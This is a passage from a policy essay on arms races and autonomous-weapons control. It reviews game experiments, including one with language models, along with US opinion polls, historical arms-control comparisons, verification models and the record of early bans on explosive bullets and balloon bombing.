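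The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The association was just significant in an analysis that accounted for first-round choices (p = 0.048) and not significant in one that did not (p = 0.113). It also applied only after both players had chosen Safe. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates are in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

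The evidence that players copy their rivals is firmer, but it depends somewhat on the method. The analysis planned in advance, which allowed each pair its own general level of recklessness, found a smaller effect that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). A rival's last move is also related to everything both players did earlier, so these figures do not isolate what caused a choice.

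The race argument implies that people will copy each other, but they also do so in ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where nobody is racing. They copy restraint as well as recklessness, so the same habit could sustain an agreement once both sides had started to keep it.

The experiment cannot show that competition made anyone reckless, because every participant had a rival. That would require a comparison with participants who developed the technology alone, or under a limit that also bound their rival. The stakes were a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a weapon's mistakes can also hurt others. Players could not talk or negotiate a rule, and they could punish a breach only by playing Unsafe themselves.

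After every round, the players saw exactly what their rival had done, which is better verification than any arms inspector could provide. They still chose Unsafe more than half the time, so good information about a rival's conduct was not enough by itself to produce restraint.

### Language models in the same game

A month later, in August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the same game, each playing against a copy of itself. Researchers already use such models as simulated participants, so it matters whether the models race as people do. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The three Gemini models chose it more often, from 73% to 83% of the time, and the other four chose it less often: GPT-5-nano 17%, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%.

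The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The table shows the share of Unsafe choices at each maximum risk, rounded to whole percentages. The figures for models come from Pham and colleagues. Those for people come from Fernández Domingos and Han and exclude the first round.

| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
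|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 58% | 12% |
| 60% | 56% | 80% | 72% | 71% | 50% | 15% |
| 90% | 56% | 70% | 54% | 63% | 57% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to risk, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The Gemini models also chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, which matched the theory more closely than people's choices did.

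GPT-5.4-nano's averages resemble those of people, but when Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice, the rival's last move carried 48% of the weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied far more among themselves than most of the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each game into eleven common patterns. Human players showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 game fell into two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

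The models' choices depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk, the share of Unsafe choices rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played. Someone running a simulated arms race with language models could therefore get either restraint or recklessness by changing how the prompt described the decision-maker.

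It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. A low rate of Unsafe choices is therefore poor evidence that a model has weighed the danger, or that it would recommend restraint to a government.

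### Whether opposition survives a rival's programme

Neither people nor language models in this game were choosing weapons. Surveys ask about weapons directly, though an answer costs the respondent nothing.

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about machines that make lethal targeting decisions. She reported in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, that 55% opposed such weapons, 26% favoured them and most of the rest were unsure. She also found that 53% supported the new campaign for a ban.

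Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, then tested how firm this opposition was. He gave some respondents a reason to want the weapons, such as protecting American troops or working better than the alternatives, and compared their answers with those of respondents given no reason. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz (2016) concluded in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* that opposition depends on context. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quoted him as saying that moral qualms "go away" when people hear that adversaries already have the technology.

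Carpenter objected to what Horowitz inferred. The Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war, appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where treaties are silent, and campaigners had argued that autonomous weapons violate it. She said he had asked people to think about short-term military need and so to set their consciences aside. In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), she also noted that most of the military personnel in her own survey had opposed the weapons. Horowitz replied that he was measuring how arguments shift opinion, not conscience, and that he had left out arguments against the weapons because opinion was already hostile to them at the start.

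Carpenter's objection is strong if the question is whether the weapons are wrong. Horowitz's approach is more useful for predicting the politics of a treaty, because opponents will certainly talk about military need. But he tested only arguments that favoured the weapons, so his experiment shows that support for them can grow but not how far counter-arguments would reduce it again.

Later polls asked explicitly about rivals. Brookings, a Washington think tank, surveyed 2,000 American internet users in August 2018. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, reported a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit group. The two surveys found nearly the same shift despite different wording.

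| Should the United States develop AI weapons? | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings, 2018, no rival mentioned | 30% | 39% |
| Brookings, 2018, adversaries already developing them | 45% | 25% |
| Gallup, 2025, no rival mentioned | 39% | 48% |
| Gallup, 2025, other nations develop them first | 53% | 32% |

Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that Gallup questioned 3,128 adults in April and May, and that strong support for AI weapons rose 13 points to 25% in the scenario with a rival. The headline names China, but Vigers and Lall describe a question about other nations in general.

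Neither poll was an experiment. Brookings asked the same people both questions, one after the other, and Vigers and Lall describe no random assignment in Gallup's poll. Respondents who have just answered the general question can easily guess the purpose of the follow-up, and some may change their answer because the new wording makes them think a change is expected.

*AI on the Battlefield?*, a 2025 preprint, avoids this problem with an experiment among 2,500 Americans. Participants became more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons when they learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. The preprint attributes the effect to security concerns. That fits the result for rivals, but an ally's programme is hardly a threat, so part of the effect may come from a sense that the weapons are becoming normal.

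*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. The experiment did not vary whether the enemy had autonomous weapons of its own, so it does not contradict the American results, but it does suggest that a more formidable opponent is not enough by itself to raise support for these weapons.

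Some opposition to autonomous weapons may be harder to shift. Two American surveys in *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) found that many people based their views on moral conviction, while others based theirs on results, especially whether the weapons would protect civilians.

### Building the weapon and wanting a treaty

People who support matching a rival may also support a treaty. A few months after Gallup's poll, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 American adults and gave them arguments on both sides. In *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%) barely differed. Support had fallen from 81% the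 year before.

Between 60% and 64% of respondents found each argument against a treaty convincing, including the race argument that constraints on America and its allies could give enemies an advantage. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favour convincing, including the argument that the weapons might get out of control. Many people must have found both sides convincing and still chosen the treaty.

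The two sets of answers are compatible, because someone can prefer that nobody has the weapon and still want it if others do. In the models, this person would rank mutual restraint above mutual racing, and mutual racing above holding back alone. That ranking fits both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, but not deadlock, in which a player prefers racing to an equal limit. The American public therefore seems more distrustful than ambitious. The answers came from different people responding to different questions, so we cannot tell from them how many individuals hold both views.

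The preprint comes closer, because it examined both attitudes in the same group of people. News of foreign competition raised support for the weapons but had no detectable effect on support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. If that result holds up, a rival's programme makes the public more eager to arm but no less willing to sign an agreement. However, this is a single American experiment, and failing to detect an effect is weaker evidence than showing that there is none.

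A February 2026 poll asked about limits set by companies rather than governments. ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, found that 53% of respondents wanted AI companies to be free to restrict how their technology is used, for example by keeping it out of autonomous weapons. Another 29% thought companies should have to give the military full access for the sake of national security. Democrats (58%) were more likely than Republicans (43%) to support the companies' right to set limits, a much wider gap than in the Maryland survey on a treaty.

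Limits on military AI get the largest majorities when survey questions mention no trade-off. In a poll for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 75% agreed that lethal decisions should involve meaningful human judgment (Rocco, *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*). That figure doesn't measure how many would still support the principle if a rival abandoned it.

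The broadest recent survey is *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), for which Ipsos polled 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The last of these had the least support in every country. The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief in the general benefits of AI, followed by a belief that military force is a legitimate tool.

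Some of the findings fit the race argument. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. Those who saw greater dangers in AI were also more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they suggest that some people see a dangerous technology as one their country must have. But these are correlations, and a hawkish person may distrust Russia and like military AI without either view causing the other.

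These findings don't measure what influences leaders. As the Program for Public Consultation noted, the American government opposed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and was developing its own while three-quarters of the public wanted a treaty. Horowitz pointed out in 2016 that most people knew little about the subject and that it was not a pressing issue for them, so a government can ignore their views and politicians can still change people's minds. The Maryland respondents also read balanced briefings before they answered, which voters in a real treaty campaign would not do.

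Nearly all the evidence on how people react to a rival's weapons comes from the United States. Rosendorf and colleagues found higher overall support for autonomous weapons in China than in the other three countries they surveyed, and Ipsos did not survey Russia, India or Israel. Little is known about whether voters in those countries would punish a leader for signing a treaty, or whether their opinion would count at all.

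## What comparisons across many weapons find

Governments have been asked many times to give up weapons, from the crossbow to the cluster bomb. A few scholars have compared these cases to find out why some rules held and others failed. Their comparisons show what governments did when faced with that choice, while experiments and polls show how people respond to a rival. The scholars work from treaties, conference records and military history, so their results are informed judgements rather than statistical estimates.

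### What separates the rules that held

*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts 2015) reviews the legal history of thirteen kinds of weapon, from poison to nuclear bombs. It identifies six properties that affect whether states will regulate a weapon.

| Property | What Watts found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | States rarely give up a weapon that reaches protected enemies or can win a war | Incendiaries, which reach dug-in troops, remain lawful against soldiers |
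| Novelty | The record is mixed | States accepted an early limit on bombing from balloons but resisted limits on submarines |
| Deployment | Widely fielded weapons resist bans, though states sometimes accept limits on their use | The United States, Russia and China resisted bans on land mines and cluster munitions |
| Medical compatibility | Weapons whose wounds army hospitals can already treat resist limits | States banned fragments that X-rays cannot detect, but not ordinary shrapnel |
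| Disruptiveness | Weapons that upset the balance of power nearly always reach the battlefield | The medieval Church failed to stop the crossbow |
| Notoriety | Public disgust makes limits easier | Campaigners turned opinion against land mines |

Watts thinks effectiveness may matter most of the six properties, but he concedes that politics, religion, timing and even personalities can outweigh them all. He also concedes that states may refuse to ban a weapon but accept limits on how they use it.

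Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, asked a narrower question, which was what makes a ban succeed. She counts a ban as successful only if states enact it and it limits how much they use the weapon. In the summary by CNAS, eight factors favour success:

1. The weapon causes needless suffering.
2. It is inherently indiscriminate.
3. It has not proved very useful in war.
4. Other weapons can do the same job.
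5. The ban is narrow and clear.
6. An earlier rule covers the weapon, and new technology has not since made it more useful.
7. Campaigners and the public oppose it.
8. Enough states join, including the ones that make or use the weapon.

Neither list includes verification. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth added it in the CNAS study, which groups the factors into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is how horrible or destabilising states think a weapon is, weighed against its military value. Feasibility depends on whether the rule draws a clear line, whether armies can obey it in practice, whether states can verify each other's compliance, and how many states have to take part. Earlier success with a similar weapon also helps. The land mine treaty, for example, probably helped bring about the later treaty on cluster munitions.

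A rule must be both desirable to states and feasible to follow. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but the states that have them value them too much to give them up. States wanted limits on submarine warfare enough to sign them, but captains could not follow the rules without giving up much of what made submarines useful, and compliance collapsed in wartime.

### The record of 44 attempts

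CNAS lists 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions treaty of 2008, and rates how each turned out. The outcomes of three ancient rules are unknown, so the table below sorts the other 41 attempts by purpose. A rule with several purposes appears only in the first row that fits.

| Purpose of the rule | Held, fully or mostly | Partial success | Held for a time, then lapsed | Failed |
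|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent needless suffering | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Limit an arms race or keep the strategic balance stable | 11 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Protect civilians only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Keep political control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rules against needless suffering have the best record, partly because armies can usually kill or disable an enemy in some other way. Rules meant only to protect civilians have the worst, with four failures and two successes. The failures include attempts to restrict submarines and the bombing of undefended cities, and the successes are the treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

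CNAS concludes from this contrast that a complete ban gives soldiers a limit they can recognise, whereas a rule that permits a weapon against some targets tends to break down in wartime. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, draws on the history of land mines to recommend regulation instead, arguing that the United States, China and Russia are more likely to comply with it than with a ban. Both can be right, because a ban may be easier to obey but harder to get the strongest states to sign.

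The second row of the table counts against the argument that race dynamics obstruct binding rules. Sixteen attempts aimed to slow an arms race or keep the strategic balance stable, and none failed outright. Competition often gave governments their reason to negotiate. However, several of these agreements covered places where states had little use for weapons, such as the moon and Antarctica. The list also leaves out most negotiations that never produced a text, where race pressure would have been the greatest obstacle.

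Four of the agreements in that row lapsed. Three of them had worked between the Cold War blocs but, according to the study, collapsed once power was spread among more states. That is a bad sign for rules on military AI, because many countries can build it.

The ratings need some caution because they date from 2022 and the cases overlap, with poison and gas accounting for several rows and land mines for two. They also measure only whether states held back, not whether the rule was the reason.

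### Where competition enters

In these comparisons, race pressure appears mainly as a weapon's military value and the fear that a rival will cheat. When a weapon is more useful, a state loses more by giving it up but also gains more if its rival does the same.

Military value is also an ambiguous explanation. The comparisons by Watts, Crootof and CNAS show that states resist limits on valuable weapons, but not whether they do so out of distrust, ambition or a simple liking for the weapon.

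The leading military power can also have more to gain from a ban than weaker states do, when a new weapon would wipe out its investment in old ones. Submarines, for example, threatened Britain's naval supremacy, though repeated efforts to ban them failed. Whether a leading power wants limits therefore depends on whether the weapon extends or undermines its lead. By that logic, countries with expensive ships and aircraft might have reason to restrict cheap autonomous drones, yet the United States and Russia oppose a treaty.

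States can also use a treaty to gain an advantage over rivals, so a government that signs one has not necessarily stopped competing. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, identifies three reasons for negotiating: disarmament, stability and advantage. He argues that policymakers usually pursue several at once, as the Nixon administration did with the 1972 treaty on missile defence.

Sceptics doubt that a serious rival would agree to any limit that mattered. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that scholars too easily imagine hostile states giving up capabilities critical to their political goals. It adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process. If so, a state may worry both that its rival will cheat and that its own government will be reluctant to punish the cheating.

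The CNAS study argues that rivalry can help enforce a rule because an enemy can retaliate against violations, but only if it can see them. It argues that Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he feared that Britain would reply in kind, not because the law forbade it.

### When inspections reveal too much

Inspections could settle fears of cheating if governments let their rivals look everywhere. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that governments refuse because a rival would also learn how to defeat them. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also sees its defences and the other weapons kept there.

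Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. Cheating does not pay if:

d × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ d × λ × G − k

As in the earlier repeated game, d is how much a state values the next period relative to this one. λ is the chance that secret work succeeds within a period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects unfinished work. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most that one can offer the other for complying. G is how much better off a successful cheater is than one that is caught and punished, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the expected loss when cheating is discovered, and the right side is the expected gain from trying.

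For illustration, suppose d is 0.99, S is 5, G is 60 and k is 1.

| Chance that secret work succeeds in a period | Detection rate needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% |
| 4% | 25% |
| 6% | 49% |
| 8% | 74% |

Small changes in how fast a state can arm greatly change how closely others must watch it. Spies and satellites may be enough in the upper rows. Lower down, the state that might arm would have to admit inspectors, and nearly the same condition would apply with a higher detection rate. Suppose that inspections that catch more than 60% of cheating would expose so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or build up its own forces. An agreement would then be possible in the first three rows but not in the last, where no level of inspection would be both convincing and safe.

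Without that danger, some agreement is always possible in the model, however large the gain from cheating. If one state cheated, perfect inspections would reveal it at once, so the other would be no worse off than if it had never signed, and both would have saved the cost of arming until then. A big first-mover advantage is therefore not enough by itself to prevent a deal.

Coe and Vaynman apply similar reasoning to ambition. They argue that even a government that believes in superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, so it has a reason to make a deal that preserves its lead. The argument depends on the two sides being able to strike an unequal bargain, in which one makes concessions on other disputes. A CCW protocol would normally impose the same duties on every party, so a leading state could reject it even though it would accept a bargain that kept it ahead. Coe and Vaynman also model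 weapons as a source of leverage over a rival, so their argument is of little help in understanding a government that wants them for fighting insurgents.

The evidence comes from three contests, one of them between the United States and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The United States demanded proof that Iraq had ended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Drawing on research that used captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam's fear for his safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the security office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Officials in Washington took Iraq's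 resistance as a sign that it had weapons to hide.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could see a battleship under construction. But factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers, and conscription gave a country trained men it could call up quickly, so limits on those forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials feared that inspections would show Japan the defences of the Philippines.

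During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow mostly limited weapons that each side could count by satellite. They accepted inspections of medium-range missiles only after negotiators found a narrower procedure that protected other secrets.

The interwar case is the most persuasive, because the same governments, with the same distrust of each other, accepted limits where spying was enough to check compliance and refused them where it was not. Iraq is weaker evidence that full inspections would have prevented war, because the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein and might have attacked anyway. Coe and Vaynman point out that the three contests account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows how much was at stake, but not how much an agreement would have saved.

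Domestic politics plays a secondary part in this account. Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks can block treaties mainly because the other side refuses inspections strict enough to satisfy them. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), she finds in her new book that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

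### Telling military use from civilian use

The danger from inspections varies with the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the variation with two dimensions.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. If the two uses look alike, other states need closer monitoring to detect a violation.

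Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use a technology. It rises as the technology becomes cheaper and people find more uses for it. Inspecting a widely used technology is riskier because inspectors learn about much more than the weapon the agreement covers.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies. Some changed enough over time to count more than once, which gave 29 cases.

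| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets after 1970. States have many ways to monitor an agreement. | 16 cases, including warships and artillery. States rely on their own intelligence or allow limited inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States often accept intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including drones since 2006 and cyber weapons. Agreements almost never emerge. |

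Nuclear technology shows why the second dimension matters. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to check which it is making. But they learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft by visiting a civilian nuclear plant, so governments could tolerate the visits.

Vaynman and Volpe use "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and which both armies and businesses depend on. Satellites entered it around 1970, as spacecraft became able to approach and dock with others. A craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one, and by then armies and businesses both relied on satellites. American and Soviet negotiators failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban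 and that the necessary inspections could expose sensitive information.

CNAS nevertheless counts anti-satellite weapons as a success, because both countries refrained from deploying them even without a formal agreement. It also rates the 1972 ban on biological weapons as generally successful, whereas Vaynman and Volpe consider it flawed because states cannot verify it. CNAS looks at whether states held back, while Vaynman and Volpe study what kind of agreement they could design. States may therefore still show restraint with a technology in the dead zone, even if it is poorly suited to a verified treaty.

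Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone because the signs of its purpose are hidden in software and its uses are spread across armies and industries. They predict that this will obstruct international controls even after states understand the technology better. Their data support the prediction more directly for drones than for AI as a whole, because they left out technologies, such as electricity, that merely improve other weapons, as much military AI does.

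They suggest regulating behaviour that others can observe instead of the possession of a technology. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage is done. This approach avoids the inspection problem but risks collapse in wartime, since the failed rules on submarines and bombing also regulated behaviour.

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is similarly pessimistic about AI governance in general. He rates AI as less favourable for coordination than successful arms control cases on most of eight dimensions. However, because he compares AI only with successes, he cannot show which of those dimensions mattered. Some failed attempts may have scored just as well.

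### Three possible rules compared

Crootof and Watts both doubted that states would ban autonomous weapons. Crootof thought states would not give up weapons that were lawful and uniquely effective, although she favoured early regulation. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applied his six properties and thought a specific agreement with meaningful support was unlikely in the near future, especially because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. States still had no treaty ten years later, which fits that forecast, but the consensus rule or a dispute over existing law could also explain it.

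The criteria are more useful for comparing particular rules. The table scores three of them from 0 (unfavourable) to 2 (favourable). The scores are rough judgements, explained below.

| Criterion | Human control of nuclear launch | Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Limits on AI that proposes targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armies would lose little of value | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The rule would prevent something widely feared or condemned | 2 | 2 | 1 |
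| The line is clear | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Armies could comply in wartime | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rivals could check without learning secrets | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Few states would need to join | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 12** | **10** | **5** | **1** |

**Human control of nuclear launch.** Most nuclear powers would lose little by keeping the launch decision with a person, and a mistaken launch could destroy them. The rule is simple, although it leaves open how far that person may rely on a computer's warning. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The rule's weak point is verification, because a rival cannot observe the software in a command system and no government would let it inspect one. A state that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might value automation more, which would lower the first score.

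A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still let armies use autonomous weapons against missiles, ships and tanks, so they would keep some of the military benefit. Many people also find it repugnant for a machine to choose whom to kill. But it is unclear whether the ban would cover an attack on a truck with soldiers inside, and an army whose drones lose contact with their operators would be tempted to let them choose their own targets. Many states can build such weapons, and inspectors would face the software problem described earlier. The wider ban on all small armed drones would be easier to check, but armies would have to give up far more.

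AI that proposes targets speeds up the search for them, which is useful to any army. A person still makes the decision, so the AI provokes less horror to weigh against its military value. A rule limiting its use might require more time for review or a minimum standard of accuracy, but neither requirement has an obvious place to set the limit, and both would be hardest to follow in an intense battle. The software also resembles civilian tools for analysing images and data, and it connects to much of what an army most wants to hide.

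Each rule in the table scores at least as high on every criterion as the rules to its right. The order therefore doesn't depend on how much weight each criterion gets, although different scores could change it.

All three rules get 0 for checking, but this matters less for nuclear launch, a difference the total scores don't show. In Coe and Vaynman's condition, the detection rate needed falls as the gain from cheating falls, and it reaches zero if cheating would leave a state no better off. The gain from cheating is small for nuclear launch, but a state could quickly gain a great deal by secretly letting its drones choose human targets.

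Governments may also refuse a treaty despite a high score. The American and Chinese leaders endorsed human control of nuclear weapons in 2024, but the United States later voted against the UN text that demanded it. The criteria are more useful for predicting whether restraint would last than whether a government will agree to make it binding.

### Did states limit only weapons they did not want?

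A long list of successful treaties may provide little evidence about race pressure if states mostly gave up weapons they did not want. Watts suggests that states may have banned chemical weapons, biological weapons and undetectable fragments as much because they were ineffective as because of the suffering they cause. CNAS likewise finds that many successful limits cover weapons of little military value.

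The overall success rate could be misleading. Suppose states sign 40 treaties. Thirty cover weapons that armies did not much want, and all of those hold. The other ten cover weapons that armies valued, and half of those hold. The success rate is 88% overall but only 50% for the valued weapons. That second rate would be lower still if it included valued weapons on which states never agreed a treaty.

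Hindsight adds to the problem, because a scholar who knows that states gave up a weapon may be more inclined to call it ineffective. Such judgements can be uncertain, as they are for gas. Watts regards its military advantage as slight, while CNAS points out that the threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which slows troops down and worsens their aim.

The best reply is that states have limited some weapons they clearly valued, including battleships and long-range missiles, so military value does not make restraint impossible. Those cases had unusual advantages, though, because few countries needed to agree and each could watch the others without inspectors. Maurer's point about advantage also applies, since a government may limit a weapon it values if the limit hurts its rival more.

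Vaynman and Volpe reduce the selection problem by including technologies on which states reached no agreement. Their most informative comparisons follow one technology over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme. By the early 1970s its missiles were in underground silos and its space rockets looked different, and the two countries agreed on limits. Satellites became harder to recognise over time. They were easy to recognise in 1967, when states banned nuclear weapons in orbit, but hard to recognise by the time later talks failed.

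Long-range missiles had not become less valuable by the 1970s, so low military value cannot explain that agreement. But American and Soviet nuclear forces had become closer to equal and reconnaissance satellites had improved, and either change could help explain it. On satellites, Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that attributed the clearer picture to differences between the rockets themselves. They have no similar evidence to rule out the effect of parity, and a state that has just caught up may be more willing to accept an equal limit than one that is still behind.

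## Limits agreed before a weapon was widely used

If governments judge a limit by whether they are ahead or behind, the best time to agree on one should be before any country leads the race. This is the main argument for setting legal limits early, before a weapon exists or before armies have used it widely in battle. States have tried this several times since 1868, with weapons including exploding bullets and blinding lasers.

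### The case for acting early and the case for waiting

Governments can give up a weapon more easily before anyone has built it, because they lose only the option of having it. Once a weapon is in service, a government that gives it up has to replace it, over the objections of the manufacturers and officers who depend on it.

Early on, governments may also not know who would win the race. This uncertainty helps an agreement only if they do not overrate their own chances. Suppose the first state to master a new weapon would gain 10 and its rival would lose 12, while a ban would leave both at 0. A state with an even chance of winning expects to lose 1 by racing (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12), so it should prefer the ban. A state that puts its own chance above about 55% should refuse. Once a leader emerges, at least one state will be above that threshold. But both can also be above it from the start,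 because nothing has yet proved either wrong.

David Collingridge argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that while a technology is new and easy to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow". *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2019 post on the ICRC's law blog that does not state the organisation's official policy, applies this dilemma to the Geneva talks. It argues that campaigners have paid much more attention to the danger of acting late than to the lack of information early on.

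That lack of information causes several problems. Campaigners cannot point to any victims. When states discussed a ban on gas shells in 1899, the American delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that nobody could yet prove such shells were cruel, since nobody had made one. Negotiators may also ban the wrong thing, because they have to guess what form the weapon will take. CNAS therefore recommends that early rules describe what a weapon is meant to do and avoid technical details that may change. Armies may also overrate a weapon they have never used. Many now regard AI as "game-changing", which makes them reluctant to rule out uses that may turn out to have little value.

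### Explosive bullets, 1868

In 1863 the Russian army developed a rifle bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, to blow up ammunition wagons. A version from 1867 also exploded on hitting flesh. Russia then asked other governments to renounce such bullets. The introduction to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868* says Russia was unwilling either to use the bullet or to let another country benefit from it.

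Russia could not have kept its lead for long, because the bullet worked in ordinary rifles and Prussia, Austria, Switzerland, Bavaria and Britain soon had their own versions. Russian delegates also warned of an arms race and its very high cost, according to *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026), a study for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders. In this case, the prospect of a race gave Russia, which had started it, a reason to propose a limit.

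Britain, the main sceptic, had the smallest army of the great powers and relied on better technology to compensate. Its delegates were willing to give up exploding bullets but resisted Prussia's wish to discuss new weapons in general, arguing that nobody could know what future weapons would be like. Sweden's delegates agreed that "one cannot prejudge the progress of science". Trobec notes that these arguments closely resemble more recent ones.

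The conference agreed on a single ban and a general principle against needless suffering. The text, ICRC's *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, covers explosive or inflammable projectiles under 400 grams, a somewhat arbitrary line between rifle bullets and artillery shells. The ban applies only in wars between its parties and lapses if a state outside the agreement joins the fighting. Britain wanted this condition, which left it free to use the bullets in colonial wars. Nineteen states eventually joined.

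A president of the ICRC later called the ban pre-emptive because states agreed to it before anyone had used the weapon. That is nearly right, although Trobec mentions a British exploding bullet that soldiers had used since 1863 to judge the distance to a target.

States have since followed the purpose of the ban but not its wording. Armies use grenades, explosive heavy machine-gun rounds and 20 mm cannon shells that weigh less than the ban's 400-gram limit. British aircraft fired incendiary bullets during the First World War. Germany threatened to try captured airmen as war criminals but backed down, according to Crimes of War, a reference work on the law of war. Yet armies have not commonly used bullets meant to explode inside a person. They give up little by this restraint, because an ordinary bullet usually puts a soldier out of action anyway. Armies still used explosive rounds against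 vehicles and aircraft, where they were useful, despite the ban.

### Bombing from balloons, 1899 and 1907

Russia also led the effort to limit bombing from the air. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* traces the idea to the programme Russia circulated in December 1898 for the first Hague Peace Conference. Balloons of the time were hard to steer and could not drop bombs accurately, so the first country to use them for bombing would have gained little immediately. The conference agreed in 1899 to ban dropping explosives from balloons or by similar new methods, but only for five years, because delegates expected more accurate airships soon.

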